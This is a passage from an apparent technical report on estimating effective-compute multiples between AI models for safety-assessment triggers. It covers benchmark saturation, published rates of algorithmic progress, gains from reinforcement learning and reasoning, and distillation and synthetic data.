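Benchmark scores can't fall much below chance or rise above 100%, and scores near either limit are a poor measure of compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, 7-billion-parameter models trained on nine different selections of data scored between 94.5% and 97.0% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 3 points in the middle of a test's range but only 0.3 points near the top (invented figures). A random difference of half a point between two runs would then change the estimated multiple by a factor of 1.12 in the middle and 3.2 near the top.

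Saturation can also make a new model look no better than the old one. If both score 97%, the estimate comes out at about 1×, even if the new model is far ahead on harder questions, so the comparison needs a harder test.

If a test is too hard for a model, a developer can measure the model's loss on the correct answers instead of counting how many it gets right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a Mamba model that never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed a smooth curve.

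Training aimed at the test is harder to detect. Researchers usually develop a data filter by trying several versions and keeping whichever scores best on benchmarks, so the filter gradually adapts to those benchmarks. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does this explicitly. It ranks a sample of web pages by how closely each resembles its nearest benchmark question, trains a classifier on the ranking, and keeps the top 10% of the text. On the ten targeted benchmarks, this gave a multiple of 1.8× to 2.8× over the best existing filters. On 39 other benchmarks, the resulting model scored 44.2, against 46.3 for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline, so its multiple there was probably below 1×.

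Selecting training text for a single test had a stronger effect. Models trained on text selected for WinoGrande scored 27.7% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while those trained on text selected for MMLU scored 53.0%.

Removing leaked test questions from the training data does not solve the problem, because the gain comes from text that resembles the questions. Selecting text by its similarity to the benchmarks' practice questions gave an average score of 62.3, compared with 62.4 when selecting by the actual test questions. Li and colleagues found no sign that leaked questions had helped their model. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, after they removed the MMLU questions they could find in their training data.

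For a trigger, the developer therefore needs some tests that the people choosing the data have never used. The same study shows how much using the tests to choose data can change an estimate. Filtering aimed at the ten core benchmarks raised the average score on them from 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline to 66.5. Filtering aimed at the 39 other benchmarks, without using the core ones, raised it only to 65.0.

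## Statistical estimates from many published models

Scaling ladders, ablations and data experiments all require training new models. An outsider comparing two companies' models usually can't do that, and a developer may want a rough figure before its own experiments finish. Both can instead make a statistical estimate from existing models. Researchers have published test scores for hundreds of language models, and the release dates and approximate training compute of many of them are public. If 2023 models do better than 2021 models trained with the same compute, their recipes are probably better, and a fitted formula can express the improvement as a yearly gain in effective compute. This gain is an average for the whole field, which the outsider or developer then has to apply to one pair of models.

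### Compute that halves every eight months

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the 2024 paper in which Ho and colleagues also estimated the Chinchilla gain. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, drawing on about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. The tests were WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older corpus of mostly newspaper text. The analysis needed each model's loss, date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, which they had for 231 models. They kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of these.

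They then added time to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss:

L = A ÷ (N·e^(a·t))^α + B ÷ (D·e^(d·t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. As t grows, each parameter and token contributes more, so a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 model that trained on more text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + d. For example, if better algorithms double the value of a parameter every 24 months and of a token every 12 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months.

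The formula has no floor because a floor was hard to estimate from the data and including one made little difference to the halving time. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The variant they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

The paper exists in two versions, and the numbers differ:

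| Version | Formulas used | Halving time | Interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| First | best ten | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6–256×) |
| Conference | preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1–12×) |
| Conference | all those compared | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (95%) | 3.0× (1.4–133×) |

Ho and colleagues summarise this in the abstract of the conference version as a halving about every 8 months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. They call it a 90% interval in the abstract but a 95% interval in the body of the paper. They also doubt the fastest halving times in their intervals.

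These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Recalculating with updated data gave the same central estimate of about 3× a year but a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. The method was not meant for short periods or single innovations. When Ho and colleagues used it to estimate the gain from the Transformer, they got 7.2× with an interval of 3.3× to 46×, while a 2020 translation experiment that they cite found 61×. Compounding their rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, but they saw no gain as large as 10,000× in their data.

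### Differences between laboratories

In the 2024 formula, a recipe's quality depends only on its date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this can't be literally true, because it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

Such differences can bias the fit if they are related to how much data or compute each laboratory used. They may well be, because laboratories learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments and then decide how much to scale up. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with much better algorithms might release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data,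 while a rival makes up for weaker algorithms with far more data. In that case, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

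He also offers a hint that the method overestimates growth. Experiments that keep the recipe fixed give a data exponent β of about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The method divides the yearly fall in loss by this exponent to get the growth rate, so an exponent nine times too small makes growth look nine times too fast. The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not to the yearly multiple, so slowing 3× a year by a factor of nine means taking the ninth root of 3, which is 1.13×, or 13% a year.

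Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that growth could be up to nine times slower than his paper estimated. He called the criticism potentially devastating.

A factor of nine is probably too large, though. Part of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37 comes from the missing floor, because an exponent fitted to total loss is smaller than one fitted to reducible loss. Leaving out the floor shrinks the yearly fall in loss by the same proportion, so the ratio of the yearly fall to the exponent hardly changes. Whitfill's equations also suggest that selection can't explain the whole difference, because selection that lowers the data exponent also raises the yearly term. If selection alone had cut the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 while datasets grew by half each year, the measured gain in data efficiency would have to exceed 28× a year for the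 true gain to be positive. The measured gain from data and parameters together was about 3×. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

### Converting benchmark scores into compute

One remedy is to measure the value of compute only among models that share a recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this using benchmark scores instead of loss. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. Because many models share some benchmarks, the scale can link an old model to a new one even if nobody tested them on the same questions. On this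 scale GPT-4, as released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability a fixed recipe gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Estimating k required several models of different sizes with the same recipe and known compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met these requirements, with four models each. Their slopes were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the average was 0.168.

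With k, a gap in capability becomes a multiple of compute. Under the old recipe b stays the same, so raising capability from C_old to C_new takes an increase in ln(F) of (C_new − C_old) ÷ k. The multiple is therefore

multiple = e^((C_new − C_old) ÷ k).

This has the same structure as the inversion formula for loss, and like that formula it doesn't require the compute of either model. Applied to capabilities that Ho, Denain and colleagues published, the formula gives:

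| Older and newer model | Capability gap | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | 0.16 | 2.2× | 2.6× | 3.8× |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.17 | 2.3× | 2.8× | 4.1× |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 0.32 | 5.0× | 6.7× | 14× |

Whether GPT-4o's multiple passes a 4× trigger depends on the choice of k. With the average slope, 4× corresponds to a capability gap of 0.23. Frontier models gained about 0.55 a year in capability, so they covered that gap in about five months.

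Errors in the capability scores also matter. The researchers compared benchmarks on which large developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 higher on the reported ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a gap of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of two in compute, half of a 4× trigger. The scores also come from finished models, so the multiples include gains made after pretraining, which Anthropic's metric left out.

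To get a yearly rate, Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated b for every model with a compute estimate and followed the models that were the most capable at their release. They left out models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones. Among the rest, b rose by 0.297 a year, and dividing this by 0.168 gives a gain of about 6× a year. The uncertainty comes mostly from k:

| Source of k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
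|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4× | 1–10× |
| First Llama models | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× | 7–50× |

The interval across the three families is 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9× a year.

The paper also roughly tests Whitfill's objection. A single regression on compute and release date across all the models, which is open to the bias he describes, gives 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Taking k from model families gives 6× a year. This difference is consistent with the regression overstating progress, but on a log scale its growth rate is about 1.7 times as fast, not nine times, and the intervals overlap.

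Using families has its own drawbacks. Twelve models from one company determine k for the whole industry. The formula also assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale, which the scaling experiments with LSTMs contradict. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test that assumption.

### Published rates from 1.1× to 300× a year

A simpler approach skips the formula. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, divided Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, into levels. For each level, he tracked the smallest training compute anyone had used to reach it and fitted a line to the decline. The slopes ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. The average, weighted by his own judgement of each level's reliability, was nearly 60×.

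The 30,000× figure comes from extrapolating less than seven months of data at one level to a full year. A commenter argued that the method is unreliable because its results are so sensitive to small choices, and suspected that two models with wastefully large training runs had driven the results. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. His overall guess for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

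Another limitation of Scher's rate is that it measures how quickly later developers reach an existing capability level with less compute, and they can learn from the leader's methods and even its outputs. A trigger needs an effective-compute multiple, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to reach a capability it never reached.

A comparison of just two models, GPT-3 and the far better gpt-oss-20b, gives a lower figure. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning training. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to between 32× and about 3,100×, so the total is uncertain by a factor of a hundred even though the two models used nearly equal compute. Part of the gain comes from reasoning training, which GPT-3 never had.

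OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation lists 20.9 billion parameters for gpt-oss-20b, of which 3.6 billion are active on each token. The compute formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, should count only the active parameters. Using the total would overstate the compute nearly sixfold and understate the gain by about the same factor.

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho collected the published estimates for pretraining and found that, including error bars, they ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Whitfill and two co-authors had estimated 3×, with an interval from 2× to 40×. Ho's own best guess for all training compute, including compute used after pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he acknowledges that this guess could easily change. He is somewhat reassured that different methods all point to several times a year. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks,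 because Scher and the Rosetta Stone paper both relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and Ho led two of the main studies.

### Two models nine months apart

Suppose a developer releases a new model nine months after its last assessed one and used the same number of FLOP for both. Physical compute then contributes nothing, and the multiple is the yearly gain raised to the power 0.75:

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Multiple after nine months |
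|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | 3× a year with growth nine times slower | 1.1× |
| 2× | low end of Ho's interval | 1.7× |
| 3× | the 2024 paper | 2.3× |
| 6× | Rosetta Stone, main estimate | 3.8× |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 5.6× |
| 20× | Scher's guess | 9.5× |
| 50× | high end of Ho's interval | 19× |

At a rate of 6.3× a year, the developer would exactly reach a 4× trigger. Published estimates fall both above and below that rate, and Ho's interval alone runs from 1.7× to 19×.

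Even a perfectly known average can't give the multiple for a particular pair of models, because it assigns the same multiple to every pair nine months apart. If the developer reused its old recipe unchanged, the true multiple is 1×, whatever the rest of the industry achieved. If it replaced its data, architecture and optimizer together, the multiple could be far above average. In an example from a footnote in the Rosetta Stone paper, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, xAI's flagship at the time, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At 10× a year, a month of progress would account for only 1.2×. The rest probably reflects differences between the two companies, or errors in the compute estimates.

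A population rate is still useful for planning. With equal FLOP, a developer keeping pace with the industry would reach 4× the effective compute in two years at a rate of 2× a year, about seven months at 10×, and about four months at 50×. The rate can also help catch mistakes. If a team multiplies its ablation results and gets 60× for nine months of work at constant compute, it should suspect that the gains overlap before concluding that it improved several times faster than the top of Ho's range.

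For two finished models, converting capability to compute is more informative than using any yearly rate. The developer can run both models on the same benchmarks and estimate k from its own models of different sizes, all trained with the old recipe. The multiple then depends on the developer's own models rather than on how fast other companies improved.

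## Gains from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining

A multiple based on pretraining alone, as Anthropic's was, leaves out much of what a recent model can do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. RL also trains the model to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Developers then add tools, such as a web browser, and scaffolding, a program around the model that splits a task into steps, keeps notes and lets the model retry.

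Loss on held-out text captures little of the gains from work after pretraining, because a model can get much better at solving maths problems without predicting web pages any better. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the later training of a smaller model. An estimate based on pretraining alone might therefore rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

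### Small enhanced models against large plain ones

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found a way to express such gains in training compute without running any experiments, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Ideally, a researcher would measure a model's score with and without the enhancement, then estimate how much more compute the plain recipe would need to reach the enhanced score. Published papers seldom contain enough model sizes for that, so the method works with pairs:

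1. Choose a paper that tests an enhancement on a benchmark, with results for plain models too.
2. Find a smaller model with the enhancement that beats a larger one without it. Ideally the two differ only in size, amount of data and the enhancement.
3. Divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's.
4. If several pairs qualify, keep the highest ratio unless there is a specific reason to reject it.

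GPT-3 came in several sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their parameter counts. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the version with 6.7 billion parameters did better with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion version did without any. The solved examples were therefore worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute (175 ÷ 6.7).

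That figure is a lower bound because the small model beat the plain 175-billion-parameter model. A plain model would need more parameters than that to match the small one, and the data don't show how many more. If the small model had done slightly worse than the large one, the ratio would have been a rough point estimate, a little too high.

With enough plain models, the researcher can instead fit a curve of score against compute and invert it, which also gives a point estimate. Davidson and colleagues sometimes did this with only two models. In one case, using about 200 times the compute raised a maths score by 20 points, and a better way of training the model that checks answers raised it by 8. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better training method had the same effect as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

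That assumption can fail badly. Google's Minerva models are versions of PaLM with extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on a benchmark of competition maths, so the gain was above 67×. A straight-line fit gave a gain of 1,700×, or 1.2 million× when Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high.

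Their results varied widely between techniques and between tests:

| Enhancement | Gain in training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26× on SuperGLUE, about 2× on two other tests | 5–50× |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | above 9× on several tests | 10× |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | above 20× on facts and maths, none on translation | 1× |
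| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | above 26× on maths | 200× |
| Scaffolding that searches through possible actions | above 10× on coding | about 80× |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | above 3,900× on following instructions, none on many other tests | 1× |

Most gains exceeded 5× and many exceeded 20×, while the extra training typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. These figures describe older models like GPT-3 and PaLM. Most of the techniques have since become standard, so a developer's last assessed model would already use them.

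Some of the figures were also too high when the paper came out. Google had trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, too few for the largest, so that model was easier to beat than it should have been. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step prompting with models whose size and training data were probably better balanced, and got only 1.2× to 2× on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the plain 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion one, and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05×. Papers also tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. No multiple can be calculated for tasks that a plain model cannot do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment through lab equipment.

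### The move to reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg used a similar method to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the result was about 9×.

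They repeated this on two maths benchmarks and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Much of this depends on guesses about which model was built from which. The Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The fitted curve is also unreliable, because OpenAI improved its pretraining recipe as it scaled up. The curve includes those improvements in the effect of compute, so it rises too steeply and makes the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was. The choice of tests probably makes the gain look larger, because reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in maths, and benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks. Even so, about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracked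 showed essentially no improvement.

The gain also required more computation when the model runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Comparing 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggested that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If that means equally on a log scale, each contributed a factor of about 3.2 to a 10× gain.

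### Whether gains bought at use belong in the multiple

With these figures, a developer that counts the whole gain reports 10×, and one that counts only the part due to training reports 3.2×, so only the first exceeds a 4× trigger.

The argument for leaving out the longer thinking is that it is not a fixed property of the trained model. The multiple depends on how much thinking the model is allowed, so a developer could get nearly any multiple it liked by changing that amount. Davidson and colleagues found that letting a small coding model attempt each problem a million times instead of a thousand was worth more than a 100× increase in training compute.

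But the trigger exists to decide whether old test results still hold, and those results describe what the old model did with the thinking time and tools its assessors gave it. If a new model can do something dangerous after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the harm is no smaller because part of the ability comes from compute at use. That compute isn't much of an obstacle either. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so 20,000 tokens take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a billionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Compute at use matters more to a company serving millions of people than to someone who needs a few good answers.

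The gain should therefore count toward a trigger. The developer can score the new model with the longest thinking and best tools that a realistic attacker could afford, and the old model with the settings the assessors used. If the assessors already let the old model reason for 20,000 tokens, both scores include the gain from that much reasoning, so it does not raise the multiple. A second comparison, with the same token budget for both models, would show how much of the multiple came from training. The developer should publish the budgets with the result.

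### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

All these estimates start from a finished model. A developer that is planning a longer RL run needs to predict its effect, much as it would use a scaling curve to predict the loss from pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. They fitted

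R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

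This curve can be inverted. The factor by which RL compute must grow to raise the score from R_old to R_new is

[(R_new − R₀)(A − R_old) ÷ ((R_old − R₀)(A − R_new))]^(1/B).

The ceiling makes the answer fragile. Three repeat runs by Khatri and colleagues put the uncertainty in A at about ±0.02. Suppose a model starts at 0.20, has reached 0.50, and has B = 1 (invented figures). The table shows how much more RL compute it needs for two higher scores, under three ceilings and under a straight line that matches the middle curve's slope at 0.50:

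| Target score | A = 0.58 | A = 0.60 | A = 0.62 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.1× | 2.3× | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| 0.59 | impossible | 13× | 5.2× | 3.3× |

The last column matters because some researchers use a straight line, in which the score rises by a constant amount each time RL compute doubles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both formulas to RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. Over the fitted range, the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Beyond it, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off, so the straight line predicted scores that were too high. A developer that wrongly assumes a straight line will underestimate the multiple near the ceiling and could skip an assessment it needed.

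Predictions also worked better for maths than for coding and planning, which the training had covered less or not at all. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports fits that accurately predicted runs with 10 to 100 times the compute in the game Craftax. Even there, the best trade-off between compute and performance did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

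Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of RL also depends on the number of attempts. On many tests, especially in maths, RL made the model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On those tests, the new model's multiple would be above 1× if measured on single attempts and below 1× if measured on 1,024. On other tests both rates improved. On a task called BoxNet, for example, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% on 1,024 tries. Success over many tries is the relevant measure for an attacker who can easily check answers.

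### Exchanging one kind of compute for the other

Even a perfect RL curve gives a multiple of RL compute, and a developer can't combine that directly with a multiple of pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Doubling the RL compute would have added less than 4% to the total, however much it improved the model.

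Pretraining compute and RL compute have no constant exchange rate either. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to a much larger mixture-of-experts model, it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Extra pretraining can replace some amount of RL up to the small model's ceiling, but no amount of RL would take the small model past it. Khatri and colleagues left scaling laws that span both kinds of compute to future work. Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that have begun this work, one relating the returns from RL to pretraining and the other fitting model size, data and compute together.

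A developer could avoid needing an exchange rate by treating pretraining and RL as a single recipe. It would pretrain models of several sizes with the old recipe, give each the same proportion of RL, and fit one curve of score against total compute. It could then use the curve to estimate how much total compute the old recipe would need to match the new model's score. This extends Anthropic's definition to both stages, but every model used to fit the curve would have to go through both, and the smallest may gain too little from RL to be useful. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, in which case the curve would have to start at a much larger and more expensive size.

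### Six months in place of a metric

Anthropic had no metric for these gains, so the six-month rule in version 2.2 of its policy counted them in calendar time rather than converting them to effective compute. In a footnote, Anthropic called combining the two "an ongoing area of research". The policy linked to the paper by Davidson and colleagues to explain what the category included. By adopting the rule, Anthropic in effect admitted that effective compute, as it defined the term, left out part of what makes a new model more capable.

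Elapsed time can substitute for a metric only if progress is steady. Anthropic informally estimated gains of 3× a year, though Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for this. At that rate, six months of improvements would be worth about 1.7×, and the 10× gain from reasoning models would equal about two years of progress. A developer could introduce that 10× gain in a single release.

The policy also checked the two conditions separately. Suppose a new model has 3× the effective compute of the last assessed one after pretraining, and comes five months later. If other improvements raise effective compute 3× a year, they multiply it by 1.6 in five months, for a total of about 4.7×. The model would still meet neither condition, and would get a full assessment only at the company officer's discretion.

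## Models trained on the outputs of other models

Reinforcement learning and scaffolding improve the new model directly. Developers also train models on another model's outputs, in which case part of the new model's ability comes from the compute used to develop the other model.

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary training text shows the student only which token came next, but the teacher also provides the probability it assigned to every possible next token, so each position carries more information. With synthetic data, the teacher instead generates text, such as textbook passages, solved problems or reworded web pages, and the student trains on it as it would on human-written text. This text can include explanations that filtering could not have found on any existing web page.

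A model trained on another model's outputs (a student) has an effective compute like any other model, but it is hard to estimate from physical compute and the value of the recipe. A better teacher improves the student even if the student's own training run, architecture and optimizer stay the same. It is also unclear what to count as the student's physical compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists three sources: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's generation of the outputs.

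### DistilBERT

DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. In its review of software progress, Epoch AI treats this as a 30- to 40-fold cut in training compute for roughly the same capabilities.

The 33× estimate of DistilBERT's gain treats 97% of BERT's score as if it were 100%, but the last few percent can take a lot of compute. If each doubling of compute raised BERT's score by 2% (an invented figure), BERT's own recipe would have reached 97% of that score with about a third of the compute, and DistilBERT's gain would be about 12×.

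The estimate that DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute may also omit the compute used to run BERT as the teacher. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training DistilBERT takes about 3.6 operations per token for every parameter in BERT, because DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters. BERT's forward pass takes another two. If the 3% covers only the student's run, including the teacher's passes raises it to about 4.7% and cuts the gain from 33× to 21×. Adding BERT's own training brings the total to about 105%, so distillation saved compute only because Google had already trained BERT.

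A developer also can't use the 33× as a multiplier for larger runs. If DistilBERT had been trained with as much compute as BERT, the multiplier would predict a model as good as a BERT trained with 33 times the compute. A student trained only to imitate BERT's outputs is very unlikely to be that good.

### From Phi-1 to Qwen3

Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic data prominent. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher who works on such data, traces their growth. Phi-1 (2023) had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material. It scored 50.6% on HumanEval, a coding test, rivalling models ten times its size. Phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on about 250 billion tokens of synthetic text and filtered web text. Phi-4 (2024) had 14 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens,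 which made up 40% of its data.

Phi-4's synthetic data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining Phi-4, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH, two tests of science and maths, so a model can outperform the one that generated its training data on particular tests.

Most later synthetic data is cheaper to make, because a small model rewrites existing web pages instead of composing new material. Tramel adds the cost of generation to the usual formula for training compute:

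total compute ≈ 6 × student parameters × training tokens + 2 × generator parameters × generated tokens.

Generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so generation adds about 15% to the training compute.

Tramel applies the formula to BeyondWeb, a 2025 method for rewriting web text. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy with 23.2 billion BeyondWeb tokens as with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an ordinary web corpus:

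| | RedPajama | BeyondWeb, 8-billion generator | BeyondWeb, 3-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.64 × 10²¹ | 1.11 × 10²¹ | 1.11 × 10²¹ |
| Generation compute (FLOP) | none | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Gain, training compute only | | 7.8× | 7.8× |
| Gain, generation included | | 5.8× | 6.9× |

The calculation assumes that the generator wrote one token for every token of training text and that none were discarded. It also omits the compute the generator needs to read the original page. If the original is as long as the rewritten version, including it doubles the generation compute and reduces the 5.8× to 4.7×.

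The quality of the generator mattered surprisingly little. Data from the 3-billion-parameter generator was statistically indistinguishable from data from the 8-billion one, and the generator with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best data. Tramel attributes this to the generator only reformatting text, which doesn't require reasoning about it. In that case, the student's knowledge comes mainly from the web pages, and we can infer little about the student from the compute behind the generator. Phi's textbook-style data is different, because the knowledge in it had to come from the generator.

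Developers have used both kinds of data in recent models. Tramel estimates that Qwen3's training data included trillions of tokens of synthetic text. For Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025), NVIDIA generated 9 million reasoning samples in eight areas of science and mathematics. These samples made up only 4% to 8% of the training mix but raised scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger model, Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, models generated practice environments for Kimi K2's later training, with tools, tasks and grading rules, and a FLOP count does not neatly capture that work.

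### Five counts for one student

Suppose a developer's last assessed model took 10 units of compute. Another company has trained a teacher with 100 units. The developer uses 5 units to generate text with the teacher and 3 units to train a student on that text. Five developers, including this one, have trained students on the teacher's outputs. Tests show that the developer's old recipe would have needed 60 units to match the student. These figures are invented.

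| Convention | Compute counted | Multiple over the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| Student's run only | 3 | 0.3× |
| Student's run and generation | 8 | 0.8× |
| The same, plus a fifth of the teacher's training | 28 | 2.8× |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 108 | 10.8× |
| Matching performance | 60 | 6× |

The counts range from 0.3× to 10.8×, a factor of 36. With a 4× trigger, the student needs a full assessment if the developer estimates effective compute by matching performance or counts all of the teacher's training compute. Otherwise, the earlier assessment applies, even though the student is much more capable than the model it covers.

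If the developer trained the teacher itself and fully assessed it, the teacher is the last assessed model, and the multiples fall to between 0.03× and 1.08×, far below the trigger. Counting all of the teacher's training is still a problem under a security rule like Anthropic's, which applied to any model with at least 1× the effective compute of an earlier one. The student's total would always exceed the teacher's own compute, so every student, however weak, would count as at least as capable as its teacher.

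### What each count hides

For safety, the developer needs to know whether the student is more capable than the last assessed model in a dangerous domain. Matching performance in that domain addresses this directly. The other four conventions add up operations, and the total can be high or low regardless of what the student has learned.

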